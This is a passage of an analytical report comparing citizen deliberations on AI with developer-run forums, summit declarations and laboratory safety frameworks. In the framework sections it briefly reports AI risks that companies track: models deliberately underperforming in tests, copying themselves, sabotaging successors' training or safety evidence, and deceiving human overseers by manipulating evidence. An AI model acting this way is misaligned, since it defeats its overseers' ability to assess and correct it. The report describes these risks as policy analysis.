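The Norwegian researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the population and recruited 207 of them, fewer than one in 100. Of these, 118 took part in one of two day-long events, in June and September 2022, and 89 served as controls. The Research Council of Norway paid for the project. NORCE's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* lists it as a partnership with Stanford and the University of Bergen. Fishkin, who invented the method, co-wrote the study.

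Participants considered whether AI should help settle refugees, decide who gets parole, and choose which people on sick leave the welfare agency should invite to a meeting about returning to work. The groups discussed the subject, voted on questions for the experts and heard the answers, then repeated the process with new points.

| Use of AI | Participants, before and after | Controls, before and after | Effect |
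|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 | +0.9 |
| Inviting people on sick leave to a meeting | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 | +0.8 |
| Parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 | +1.0 |

On this scale, 4 means neither support nor opposition. Participants went from roughly neutral to "support somewhat" on refugees and sick leave. On parole, they started slightly opposed and ended slightly in favour. Each effect has a margin of error of about half a point, so all three are clearly above zero, but the differences between them are not meaningful.

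Participants also felt they knew more. After subtracting the controls' change, their ratings of their own knowledge improved on a five-point scale by about 0.4 points for AI and about 0.5 points for how the authorities currently settle refugees and choose people for the meetings. These ratings may overstate what people learned, because a confident speaker can leave an audience feeling well informed without teaching it much.

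The sample matched the population well on income and sex but not on education. Sixty-one per cent of participants had higher education, compared with 37 per cent of everyone drawn. The researchers reweighted the answers by age, sex and county and got essentially the same results, but the reweighting did not correct for education, where the gap was widest. The education gap could matter because NORCE reports that concerns about AI in the public sector vary with party and social background.

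The study also predates ChatGPT. The participants judged software that sorts cases for officials, and many had probably never used a chatbot. The study is still good evidence that a day of learning and discussion can raise support for particular uses of AI, but the size of the effect could easily be different now that most people have their own experience of AI.

### Young Americans and biased algorithms

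In July 2024, 430 first-time voters met in Washington for four days in a poll called America in One Room: The Youth Vote. The organisers drew them from a stratified sample of the country's 30,000 high schools, and 250 similar young people formed the control group. One session covered AI, the economy and taxes. Policy experts from both main parties checked the briefing.

Stanford CDDRL's *Historic America in One Room Deliberative Poll Releases Data* (2024) reports that support for a federal role in preventing the sale or use of biased algorithms rose from 48.6 to 54.5 per cent, or by about 25 people out of 430. This created a majority, but other opinions changed far more. Support for a federal minimum wage of $15 fell from 62 to 48 per cent, and opposition to repealing the Affordable Care Act, the main American law on health insurance, rose from 52 to 72 per cent. Stanford CDDRL lists the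 result on algorithms under a sentence about falling support for progressive policies, although support rose.

The figures cover only the participants, but the formula also needs the control group's change. Even that might not be enough, because Participedia indicates that the control group also received the briefing materials. If the controls read them, subtracting their change would also remove whatever the participants learned from reading, and the result would understate the effect of the whole process.

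The participants became less supportive of several forms of government intervention in the economy, but more supportive of intervention against biased algorithms. Nathanael Fast, whose centre at the University of Southern California helped to run the poll, said the students strongly believed that government should play a key role in making AI safe.

### The national poll of October 2025

Stanford's National Deliberation on AI Policies, the poll on Colorado's AI law, had a control group of 273 people for its 202 national participants and one of 67 for its 52 participants from Colorado. The poll's proposals covered consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of companies that build or use AI systems. Arnold & Porter explains that these responsibilities included a duty to disclose the use of AI.

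A separate sample from Colorado let researchers ask whether people who would live under the law judge it differently from other Americans, but it was too small to detect modest differences. The margin of error for Colorado is about twice the national one. If we assume, for illustration, that individual changes have a standard deviation of 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, the margin would be about 0.5 points for the national sample and 1.1 for Colorado. A shift as large as the Norwegian ones, about 1.5 points on this scale, would show up in both samples. A shift of 0.8 points would be clear nationally but indistinguishable from chance in Colorado.

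The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compared the results with those of both control groups in a separate final report. The lab's public summary describes the design but gives no figures for individual proposals. It therefore does not show whether discussion made people more or less favourable to the law, or whether Coloradans and other Americans changed their views in the same direction.

### Does discussion make people less worried about AI?

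Most of the evidence suggests that people view AI more favourably after learning about it and discussing it. The Norwegian participants did, and members of the Swiss assembly reported a more favourable view on average in their exit survey, a change the EPFL AI Center describes as statistically significant. The organisers of the People's Panel in London noticed that members became more hopeful once they had seen the limits of the tools. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, says that deliberative polls can increase optimism about AI, though it is still unclear how this varies between groups of people.

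Neither the Swiss assembly nor the People's Panel had a control group. This may matter less than it seems in Switzerland. The Norwegian controls moved by less than 0.1 points on all three uses, so a before-and-after comparison in Norway would have given nearly the right answer. The Swiss assembly's first and last days were two weeks apart, and news in that time is unlikely to have made the public much fonder of AI. More plausibly, some of the 39 members who answered wanted to be kind to hosts they had come to like. A control group would not have removed that effect, because its members would not have met the hosts. The evidence from London is weaker still, since it is an impression of 11 people and not a survey.

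People can also come to view AI more favourably without worrying about it less. Someone who learns that AI reads medical scans well and that criminals use it to imitate voices can become both more enthusiastic and more afraid. The Swiss members came to like AI more, yet their proposals included audits and a new tax. In the American youth poll, opinion shifted towards more government protection. People may accept AI more readily when they expect strict rules, in which case support for using it and for regulating it would rise together.

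The Norwegian questions concerned three uses of AI in decisions by public officials, and a person could correct each decision. A participant could support all three uses and still fear losing control of much more capable systems. The study therefore cannot show whether discussion would reduce the worry about uncontrollable AI that most respondents expressed in the Swiss survey.

### Information, trust or the choice of examples

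Arnesen and colleagues found that knowledge and support rose together. This fits the explanation most flattering to organisers, that people change their minds because they are better informed. It does not prove it, because the same day of talks and discussion could have raised knowledge and support separately.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment without group discussion. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and asked them about 65 policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. Of these proposals, 34 were about AI chatbots and the rest were about voting, climate, taxes and benefits. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with one of six AI models for about ten minutes on average, while the others chatted with a model about travel. Opinions tended to change in the same direction as in the original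 polls among participants who discussed the proposals, but not among those who talked about travel.

This suggests that the arguments account for part of the change in opinion, since people moved the same way without a moderator, a panel of experts or a room full of strangers. But while the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on the scale from 0 to 10 in the original polls, it was practically unchanged after the chatbot conversations. Hearing from people on the other side probably explains some of that difference. Hewitt and colleagues caution that chatbots may change minds in quite different ways from deliberation, even when the results look alike.

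The effect of trust is harder to isolate. In the youth poll, the share of participants satisfied with American democracy rose from 29 to 58 per cent over the long weekend, and 96 per cent rated the event highly. Participants who leave more satisfied may trust the federal government more in general, and so be more willing to let it police algorithms. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same people became less willing to have the government pay for college tuition or raise the minimum wage. In Switzerland, where an AI research centre hosted the assembly, goodwill towards the hosts could more easily have extended to the technology.

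Arnesen soundly advises organisers to provide balanced information and a diverse set of experts, but the choice of examples may matter as much as either. Officials in Norway already decide where refugees live and whom to invite to a meeting, so participants were comparing AI with existing procedures that have faults of their own. Support for using AI in parole decisions, where a mistake can keep someone in prison or endanger the public, was lower than for the other two uses both before and after the discussion. If the organisers had chosen three uses as contentious as parole, they would probably have reported a much more cautious public, even if the discussion had raised support by the same amount. Balanced arguments about each use cannot correct for a list made up mostly of uses that people find easy to accept.

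Examples also seem to influence opinion during the discussions. Goyal and colleagues used an AI model to code 6,232 statements from a 2021 American poll on political reform, climate and the economy. When the speakers in a group favoured a proposal, the group's average opinion moved towards it, even among members who had not spoken on it. The link was stronger when speakers supported their views with examples or anecdotes. Whether a statement contained a new idea made no detectable difference. The analysis cannot prove cause and effect, because people may have spoken in favour of a proposal after the briefing had already convinced them. Still, it suggests that a good story about AI catching a tumour or a faulty algorithm ruining a family could influence a group more than another fact in the briefing.

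Organisers could separate some of these causes by adding a second control group. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers*, a poll on the future of the state, had one control group that received the video briefing and one that did not. In an invented example, support for a proposal rises by 1.0 point among participants, 0.6 among controls who saw the briefing and 0.1 among controls who did not. The total effect is 0.9 points, of which the briefing accounts for 0.5 and the discussion and the experts for 0.4.

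Trust and the choice of examples could still affect both parts. To isolate their effects, organisers would have to randomly assign participants to different hosts or different uses of AI, then ask everyone the same general questions. That would be expensive. The Norwegian researchers needed about 116 names for each person they recruited, so another group of 100 would have required more than 11,000 names.

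## Processes that developers sponsored or agreed to answer

Developers also consult the public, and comparing their exercises with the independent panels helps show what independence changes. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) describes projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (Collective Intelligence Project, 2023) reports on an early case that began outside the industry, in which 1,000 Americans ranked their concerns about AI, with OpenAI as a committed audience. Meta then held forums on chatbots, and in November 2025 it joined five other companies in a forum on AI agents.

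| Process | Who paid | Who set the question | Who had to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ranking, June 2023 | Foundations and other grant-makers | The non-profit that ran it | OpenAI, which had promised to respond |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | Meta | Meta, working with Stanford | Meta, which promised to publish the results and later to report how it used them |
| Forum on AI agents, November 2025 | Not stated in the public summaries | Stanford and six companies | No company made a specific promise in the summaries |

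### How 1,000 people ranked 136 statements

The participants matched the American population by age, sex, income and region. The organisers asked them what they wanted to ensure in making AI safe for the public. Over two weeks they voted on possible answers using All Our Ideas, a website where people choose between two statements at a time. The organisers wrote the first 92 statements. Participants could submit their own, and 44 of these were added, making 136.

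The Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and three other grant-makers funded the ranking, not OpenAI. But the organisers designed it to find out which risks developers should build tests for. They told recruits that the results would inform decisions at leading AI laboratories, which gave people who thought those laboratories should not exist little reason to sign up.

The 136 statements form 9,180 possible pairs, far more than one person would be willing to judge, so the website pools everyone's votes to give each statement a score. The Collective Intelligence Project describes this score as the ratio of wins to losses, but the published scores, which run from 20 to 67, make sense only as percentages, because a ratio of 67 would mean 67 wins for every loss. The top statement therefore won about two-thirds of its comparisons.

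Every contest has one winner and one loser, so the average score is 50 whatever people think of the statements. The score therefore measures a statement's priority relative to the others rather than how much people support it. Even if all 1,000 participants had passionately agreed with all 136, many statements would still have scored below 50. Small gaps between scores also mean little, because with 150 votes on a statement the margin of error would be about 7 or 8 points, more than the gap between first place and fifth.

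The 1,000 participants produced a ranking by voting alone, without a briefing, experts or deliberation, so they were not a mini-public. The method is closer to an opinion poll in which respondents can write some of the questions.

### What came first and what came last

The top-scoring statement, with 67, was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work. Its author added that "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". A call for sufficient regulation scored 66. A call for controls such as fact-checking and the detection of hate speech and planned violence scored 64, as did a statement that AI should help people and not hurt them. A statement against using AI for "subversive purposes" came fifth, with 63.

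Participants had written all five winning statements. If authorship made no difference, the chance of that would be about 0.3 per cent. *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), an account by Citizens Foundation, the group behind the website, concludes that the public had expanded the experts' agenda. That is partly right, but most of the winning statements are also very broad. The organisers had written theirs to match possible tests. One, for example, said that a language model should not pretend to be human. Someone choosing between that and a statement about AI helping people can reasonably pick the second because it seems to include the first.

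The same problem affects the main finding, that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores in each. From highest to lowest, the order was:

1. Oversight
2. Understanding
3. Governance
4. Misuse
5. Performance and truthfulness
6. Advanced AI
7. The structure of the AI industry
8. Diversity and inclusion
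9. Social and economic effects
10. Legality
11. Ethics and behaviour
12. Effects on thinking
13. Wellbeing
14. Access, and who is affected
15. Avoiding heavy-handed rules

People may have chosen good oversight because it would help with nearly every risk on the list, not because they thought the risks were minor. Their choice still shows that they wanted somebody to be in charge.

Among the specific risks, misuse came first. "Advanced AI", which covered systems taking over or developing survival instincts, came third, ahead of bias and of effects on jobs and inequality. In the 2025 Swiss survey, malicious use also ranked first, and uncontrollable AI ranked above job losses and biased decisions. The similarity is more convincing because the two surveys used different methods in different countries.

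The evidence that voters worried about over-reliance is weaker than the headlines suggest. It comes mainly from the top statement, which combines two ideas, so a voter could have chosen it because they wanted better explanations. The category on critical thinking and other mental abilities, where one would expect this worry to appear, came 12th, although it contained only three statements.

The lowest score, 20, went to a call to scrap regulation and let AI "run wild". The organisers concluded that people "reject the 'Wild West'". The voters wanted rules, but not the strictest ones proposed, as the third-lowest score, 35, went to a statement that AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons.

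Participants could not vote on whether to build AI at all. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and statements they judged impossible to act on, such as one saying that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". They had set these criteria beforehand, so they did not invent one to remove an awkward result. But a developer could act on that statement by stopping work, while the organisers kept a call to abolish regulation, which no company can do. The low score for the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests that a ban would have had little support, but a vote on the removed statement would have shown whether it did.

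### OpenAI's response

After the vote, six participants met OpenAI at a roundtable. The organisers had contacted the first few people who expressed an interest and checked that they were serious, so the six were volunteers rather than a sample. One daily ChatGPT user compared it to satellite navigation, which has left many people unable to navigate with a map, and admitted to "falling into that same trap". Another feared that AI would eventually make every decision better than people could, and that people would lose control of their lives as governments came to rely on it. A third was surprised to hear that chatbots do not generally learn from their conversations with users, and wished that this were public.

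The organisers then made six recommendations, mostly to companies:

- monitor the effects of AI systems after release;
- develop tests for over-reliance;
- show that they enforce their rules on acceptable use;
- share data on what people use the systems for;
- explain the technology in plain language;
- create lasting forums for public input.

Roundtable participants could comment on the recommendations, but they did not draft or approve them as members of a citizens' panel would.

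OpenAI replied in two paragraphs of the Collective Intelligence Project's report. The company agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation and clearer explanation. It pointed to work it had already published or started, including its safety document for GPT-4, a network of outside testers and the grants for ten projects on public participation that Moats and Ganguly later reviewed. It also said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations. It did not announce a new test, set a date or mention how it enforced its usage rules.

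OpenAI had promised only to attend, consider and respond, and it did all three, which is about the least a company can do after agreeing to listen. A promise to accept or reject each recommendation and give a reason would have been more useful. It would have taken the company very little effort and let outsiders check its progress a year later.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has held what it calls Community Forums since 2022, beginning with one on climate misinformation and one on bullying in virtual reality. In June 2023 it announced a forum on generative AI and promised to release the findings so that other companies and researchers could use them (Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023)).

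The forum was a deliberative poll held over a weekend that October, with 1,545 participants and a control group of 1,108. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, record that Meta chose the four countries (Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States), all of which have many Meta users. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials. Participants considered 38 proposals on the principles that should guide how chatbots deal with users. The table shows, for some of these proposals, the share of participants in favour after the discussions.

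| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even without telling the user | 30% | 25% | 38% | 34% |
| Use them if the user knows | 78% | 74% | 84% | 75% |
| Use them if the user knows and can see and delete them | 83% | 81% | 88% | 78% |
| Be as humanlike as possible, even if the user does not know | 24% | 15% | 19% | 19% |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 63% | 58% | 62% | 52% |
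| Offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 78% | 78% | 77% | 73% |

People accepted many things as long as users knew about them, but only about 37 per cent in each country thought informed users should be free to have a romantic relationship with a chatbot.

Participants also became more positive about AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 66 to 75 per cent in Spain and from 50 to 54 per cent in the United States. But the share who believed that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points in each country. These figures do not subtract the change among controls.

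Meta's own summary, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, is less precise than Stanford's report. In it, Broxmeyer (2024), who was Meta's governance director, writes that agreement with using past conversations, provided people are informed, rose through deliberation. Stanford's country figures show that it rose in Spain and the United States but slipped in Brazil and Germany. The version that rose in all four countries also let users see and delete their history, a condition the summary leaves out. Broxmeyer also writes that participants' perspectives changed by as much as 20.5 per cent. In Stanford's report, 20.5 points is the largest gain on a quiz question about what it means when a chatbot "hallucinates", so Meta seems to have counted a gain in knowledge as a change of opinion. The largest shift in the main results on the proposals was about 16 points.

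These are small errors, and readers can find them because Stanford published the full results. But a poll's sponsor can decide which answers to emphasise. The result on romance, among the clearest in the forum, is missing from Meta's list of key findings.

When the results came out in April 2024, Meta said only that its teams were reviewing them. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, which it updated in March 2026, Meta says the findings guided features that tell users about AI, such as notifications, and informed its strategy on what chatbots may remember. It says they also helped a design team choose a more neutral default for AI agents. Meta names no product or date for any of these changes. It says that concern for vulnerable users influenced its product strategy, but does not say what it did about romantic chatbots.

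Meta says the forum on bullying played a direct role in a more definite change, the addition of "mute assist", a speech-detection tool for people who build public virtual worlds. The existence of such a tool is much easier to check than a forum's influence on a strategy.

A second forum on generative AI followed in October 2024, with 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) reports a control group of 1,033. Participants discussed how personal and proactive AI agents should be. They wanted agents to remember earlier conversations, especially if users had control, and preferred agents adapted to their culture over standard ones. They also favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues.

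Critics had evidently asked what happened to the results. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* announced that Meta would disclose more about how it uses them. The lab would also hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them how the company had responded. This is an improvement, since many public consultations never contact participants again. But Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, also updated in March 2026, lists findings and no product changes.

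### Six companies and the forum on AI agents

Stanford's lab extended the format to several companies in November 2025 with an Industry-Wide Forum of 503 people from the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build many of the most capable models, did not. The Collective Intelligence Project advised the organisers. It also vetted the briefing materials, along with the Center for Democracy and Technology and several academics.

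It is unclear who was in charge of the forum. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* says the lab led it, while Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* uses the words "we conducted". Neither summary says who paid. This matters for the test of independence because a university can more easily set an awkward question when it invites companies to a forum than when it runs one for them.

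Meta says the guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive or low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and they preferred being asked about their cultural norms to having the agent guess them from their location or language.

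These answers are sensible, and a designer could use them immediately. An approval step before a payment is easy to build, and a company can choose which payments need one. But the companies' published reactions suggest that they heard little that was unwelcome. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which the company already focused on. Meta's page, updated four months after the forum, lists no product change, though it may have been too soon for one. Stanford planned a second forum for 2026 with more companies and a wider agenda.

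### What sponsors can change and what they do not ask

A developer can act on public input without waiting for a parliament. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, which sets out how it intends the models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people largely agreed with the document and that the company changed parts of it where they did not. OpenAI could make these changes itself, whereas an independent panel has to persuade someone else to make them. But OpenAI also decided which disagreements warranted a change.

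A company can abandon public input just as easily. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans for principles to guide a model, then trained one on the result. Landemore, who wants the heads of AI companies to consult the public on a far larger scale, notes that this model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. Although the experiment had worked, nothing obliged Anthropic to repeat it, and in January 2026 the company published a new constitution for its Claude models that a small internal team had written with help from outside experts and the model itself, but not from the general public.

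The larger weakness is in the choice of questions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, an invitation to the 2023 forum, listed misuse, the displacement of workers and human dependence on AI as potential risks. But the agenda concentrated on how chatbots should behave, and two of its 12 topics concerned romance. When Americans chose among 136 concerns a few months earlier, a statement about people becoming too attached to chatbots as partners or friends was among the five lowest, with a score of 37. Large majorities in Meta's forum opposed romantic chatbots, but people can support a limit without thinking it urgent. Asking participants only what they support doesn't show whether they would rather have spent the weekend on other topics.

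None of these processes asked whether companies should build more capable AI, or how fast. The omission is especially clear on Meta's page about the 2024 forum, where the company says "personal superintelligence" is on the horizon and treats the public's wish for personalised agents as guidance on the way there. People can want a chatbot to remember their conversations without agreeing to superintelligence. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* gives a practical reason for asking about limits on agents, since companies are already deploying them and making these decisions by default. This is a good reason to hold the forum, but it also means that the public joins the discussion after the most important decision.

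Companies can answer that such questions belong to governments. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* quotes OpenAI's description of its efforts as "complements rather than substitutes" for regulation, and says that Meta took a similar view of its forums. It would be odd for Meta to let 1,545 people decide the pace of an entire industry, but it could ask them about its own pace and publish their answer without promising to follow it.

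Funding from outside the industry does not solve this problem by itself. The foundations that funded the 2023 ranking did not sell chatbots, but the organisers still removed the statement against developing AI. The academics in Brussels told their facilitators to discourage much the same objection. In both cases, the organisers wanted usable results, and a flat refusal did not seem useful to them. The panels in Belgium, Switzerland and Ireland did not call for a halt either, so a more open agenda might not have changed the outcome. But their members had more room to bring up the power of AI companies, and the Belgian panel made it one of its nine messages.

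Developers can also ask participants who should have power over a technology. In November 2025 Meta held a forum with 550 people in India and the United States on wearable devices, such as glasses with cameras. Meta's list of guiding questions includes who should decide the rules or norms for the technology. The company could ask the same question at its next forum on AI.

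## How the public's priorities compare with those of summits and laboratories

Members of the independent panels were freer than participants in the companies' forums to say which harms matter most. Governments have published their own priorities in the texts of the AI summits held since 2023, and developers have published theirs in safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

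### What the governments at Bletchley put first

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed in November 2023, concentrates on frontier AI. Its signatories warned of deliberate misuse and of AI systems that do not follow human intentions. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier models making disinformation worse. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) similarly records that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

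The declaration leaves most other harms to other bodies. *After the Summit* (Hawes and Hall, 2023) quotes the passage in which governments welcomed work on fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and human oversight in "existing fora and other relevant initiatives". The chair's summary names some of these: the Council of Europe's negotiations on a treaty on AI and human rights, G7 projects on disinformation and elections, and a separate summit on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had held.

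Both texts call these other harms urgent. Summit participants said current risks deserved as much energy as frontier risks, though they disagreed about which should come first. But nearly everything they agreed to do concerned frontier models. They backed a scientific report on frontier AI, and some countries and companies agreed to have new models tested before release. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, whose remit did include bias and misinformation.

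Hawes and Hall think it reasonable to suspect that large technology companies, which are known to play down the harms their products already cause, influenced the summit's focus on long-term risks. They still defend the agenda, because no other forum seemed about to organise work on those risks and they saw little sign that the summit had held back work on others. They find it harder to defend the guest list, which left out many non-governmental organisations.

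The chair's summary also partly addresses the London panel's complaint about the lack of discussion of practical safeguards against AI as a weapon of mass destruction. Participants had discussed several safeguards behind closed doors. One was to presume a model dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, with "gates" it must pass before release. Others were government tests early in training, limits on how often a system may fail or surprise its users, and an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. Participants put these ideas off to later summits, so although they had raised the subject, the panel was right that little had come of it.

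### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul summit in May 2024 kept the focus on frontier risks, but its declaration gave innovation and inclusion equal standing with safety. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised there to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

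The Paris summit of February 2025 had a much broader agenda. Its five themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The closing statement covered labour markets, energy use, unequal access and market concentration, and gave little space to catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain did not sign it.

The Indian government organised the New Delhi summit of February 2026 around "people, planet and progress". Only one of its seven working groups was on safe and trusted AI. The others dealt with subjects such as skills, social inclusion, science and wider access to computing power.

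Over these four meetings, the summits moved closer to the panels' concerns, while most of the detailed work on catastrophic risk passed to the companies' frameworks and the national safety institutes. Comparing the panels only with Bletchley therefore overstates how much their priorities differ from those of the summits as a whole.

### Which capabilities the laboratories track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes other areas that the company is studying but doesn't yet track in the same way, including models that work alone for long periods, copy themselves, or deliberately underperform in tests. The company removed persuasion from the framework and deals with it through its rules for model behaviour and its limits on political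 campaigning.

OpenAI was still applying this framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said the company would revise the framework to suit more capable models.

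Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers three kinds of misuse: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, and large-scale harmful manipulation. It also covers AI that can do machine-learning research, and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The April 2026 version added a lower tier of thresholds for risks that are significant but not yet severe.

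The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, describe AI systems that could:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons;
- replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, with effects comparable to those of Covid-19 or worse;
- carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
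- automate research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security.

Anthropic expects sabotage to become a danger first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence staff use to judge their safety. It currently tests whether its models can automate AI research, but not other kinds of research. The models would cross the threshold for this capability if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if they plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. All three companies track this capability, which could bring on every other danger faster than people can prepare.

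None of the three frameworks has a threshold for job losses, discrimination, privacy or environmental damage. The companies deal with some of these in other ways. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on social effects, and Google DeepMind points to Google's AI principles. A company may therefore take a harm seriously without including it in its framework, but a harm that is left out cannot trigger the framework's strongest measures, such as holding back a model.

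### Harm by harm

The table compares three panels with the Bletchley texts and the laboratories' frameworks. A harm is "central" for a panel if it was a main subject of at least one recommendation, message or issue, for the Bletchley texts if governments treated it as a main concern about frontier AI, and for the frameworks if at least two of the three companies track it. "Mentioned" covers anything less, including harms that governments passed to other forums. Some of these marks are judgement calls and could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

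| Harm | London, 2023 | Belgium, 2024 | Switzerland, 2025 | Bletchley texts, 2023 | Laboratories, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and cyber misuse | Mentioned | Mentioned (cyber) | Central (cyber) | Central | Central |
| Loss of control | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central | Central |
| Disinformation | Mentioned | Central | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Jobs | Central | Central | Central | Mentioned | Absent |
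| Dependence on AI | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central | Absent | Absent |
| Privacy | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Absent |
| Discrimination | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
| Environment | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
| Concentrated power | Mentioned | Central | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned |

Harm to jobs is the only harm that all three panels treated as central, and no framework tracks it. The London panel treated only one harm as central because most of its recommendations were about who should govern AI, not particular harms. The London and Belgian panels each touched on all nine harms, while the Swiss proposals left out discrimination and concentrated power. A column for the Paris summit would mark jobs and the environment as central.

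### Where they agree

The panels, the governments and the companies all worry about misuse. The London members asked for safeguards against weapons of mass destruction, the Belgians wanted a common European cyber defence, and the Swiss proposed a federal task force on cybercrime. Malicious use also ranked first in the Swiss survey and first among the specific risks in the 2023 American ranking. The public's concerns therefore extend beyond the harms that AI already causes.

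They also share a wish for binding rules. The London members wanted laws with penalties, and several participants at Bletchley thought voluntary promises would need a legal footing "in due course". Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough. Its chief executive proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026). The same month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards.

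This agreement is only partial. The companies mostly have in mind rules for developers of frontier models, whereas the panels also wanted obligations on employers, on social media platforms and on public bodies that use AI. Anthropic also says it cannot commit to its own recommendations for the industry unless competitors do the same. It argues that if one careful company stopped development while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

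On transparency, Anthropic has a plan similar to the London panel's "black box flight recorder". It intends to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The logs could serve the panel's purpose, but Anthropic would decide who reads them, whereas the panel wanted outsiders to see the record when something went wrong. Anthropic does promise to publish reports on the risks of its models, with some redactions, and to have at least one external expert review the reports on its most capable models.

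Everyone in the table except the Swiss emphasised international cooperation. The London panel and the Belgians wanted a global body or global agreements, and governments at Bletchley commissioned an international scientific report. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules so that developers do not gather where regulation is weakest. Only the London panel wanted ordinary citizens to sit on a global body.

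### What each side leaves out

The frameworks leave out most of what the panels discussed, but the panels also have large gaps. Biological weapons, the danger that all three companies track most closely, do not appear in the Belgian messages or the Swiss proposals. None of the three panels made a recommendation about AI that speeds up AI research. This omission also affects their other proposals, because a ten-year plan to retrain workers is of little use if the technology changes completely within three years.

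The row on loss of control covers two different concerns. Panel members wanted people to make the important decisions, while the companies worry about AI systems that would deceive those people. A rule that a doctor must confirm every diagnosis does not protect against a system that manipulates the evidence the doctor sees. The panels' demand for human control is a sensible response to careless use of AI, but it addresses only part of what specialists mean by loss of control.

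The laboratories pay some attention to concentrated power. Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to rapid changes in the "global balance of power". At that level, the company recommends controls to stop any insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", from misusing the most capable systems. These controls protect against a rogue employee or executive, but the Belgian members objected to a few companies deciding how AI develops even when everyone in them obeys the rules. OpenAI argues that competition helps to prevent concentration, but the argument is weakened by the fact that only a handful of companies can afford to compete.

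The panels' silence about extinction and similar outcomes does not show indifference, since people can fear something without knowing what to ask a government to do about it. In November 2026, Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* reported a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A quick answer to a pollster is weaker evidence than a considered proposal, "somewhat concerned" may mean only mild worry, and the poll was taken three years after the London panel and in another country. But the result is consistent with the Swiss survey, in which most respondents worried about uncontrollable AI although the assembly made no proposal about it.

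### What 272 experts thought

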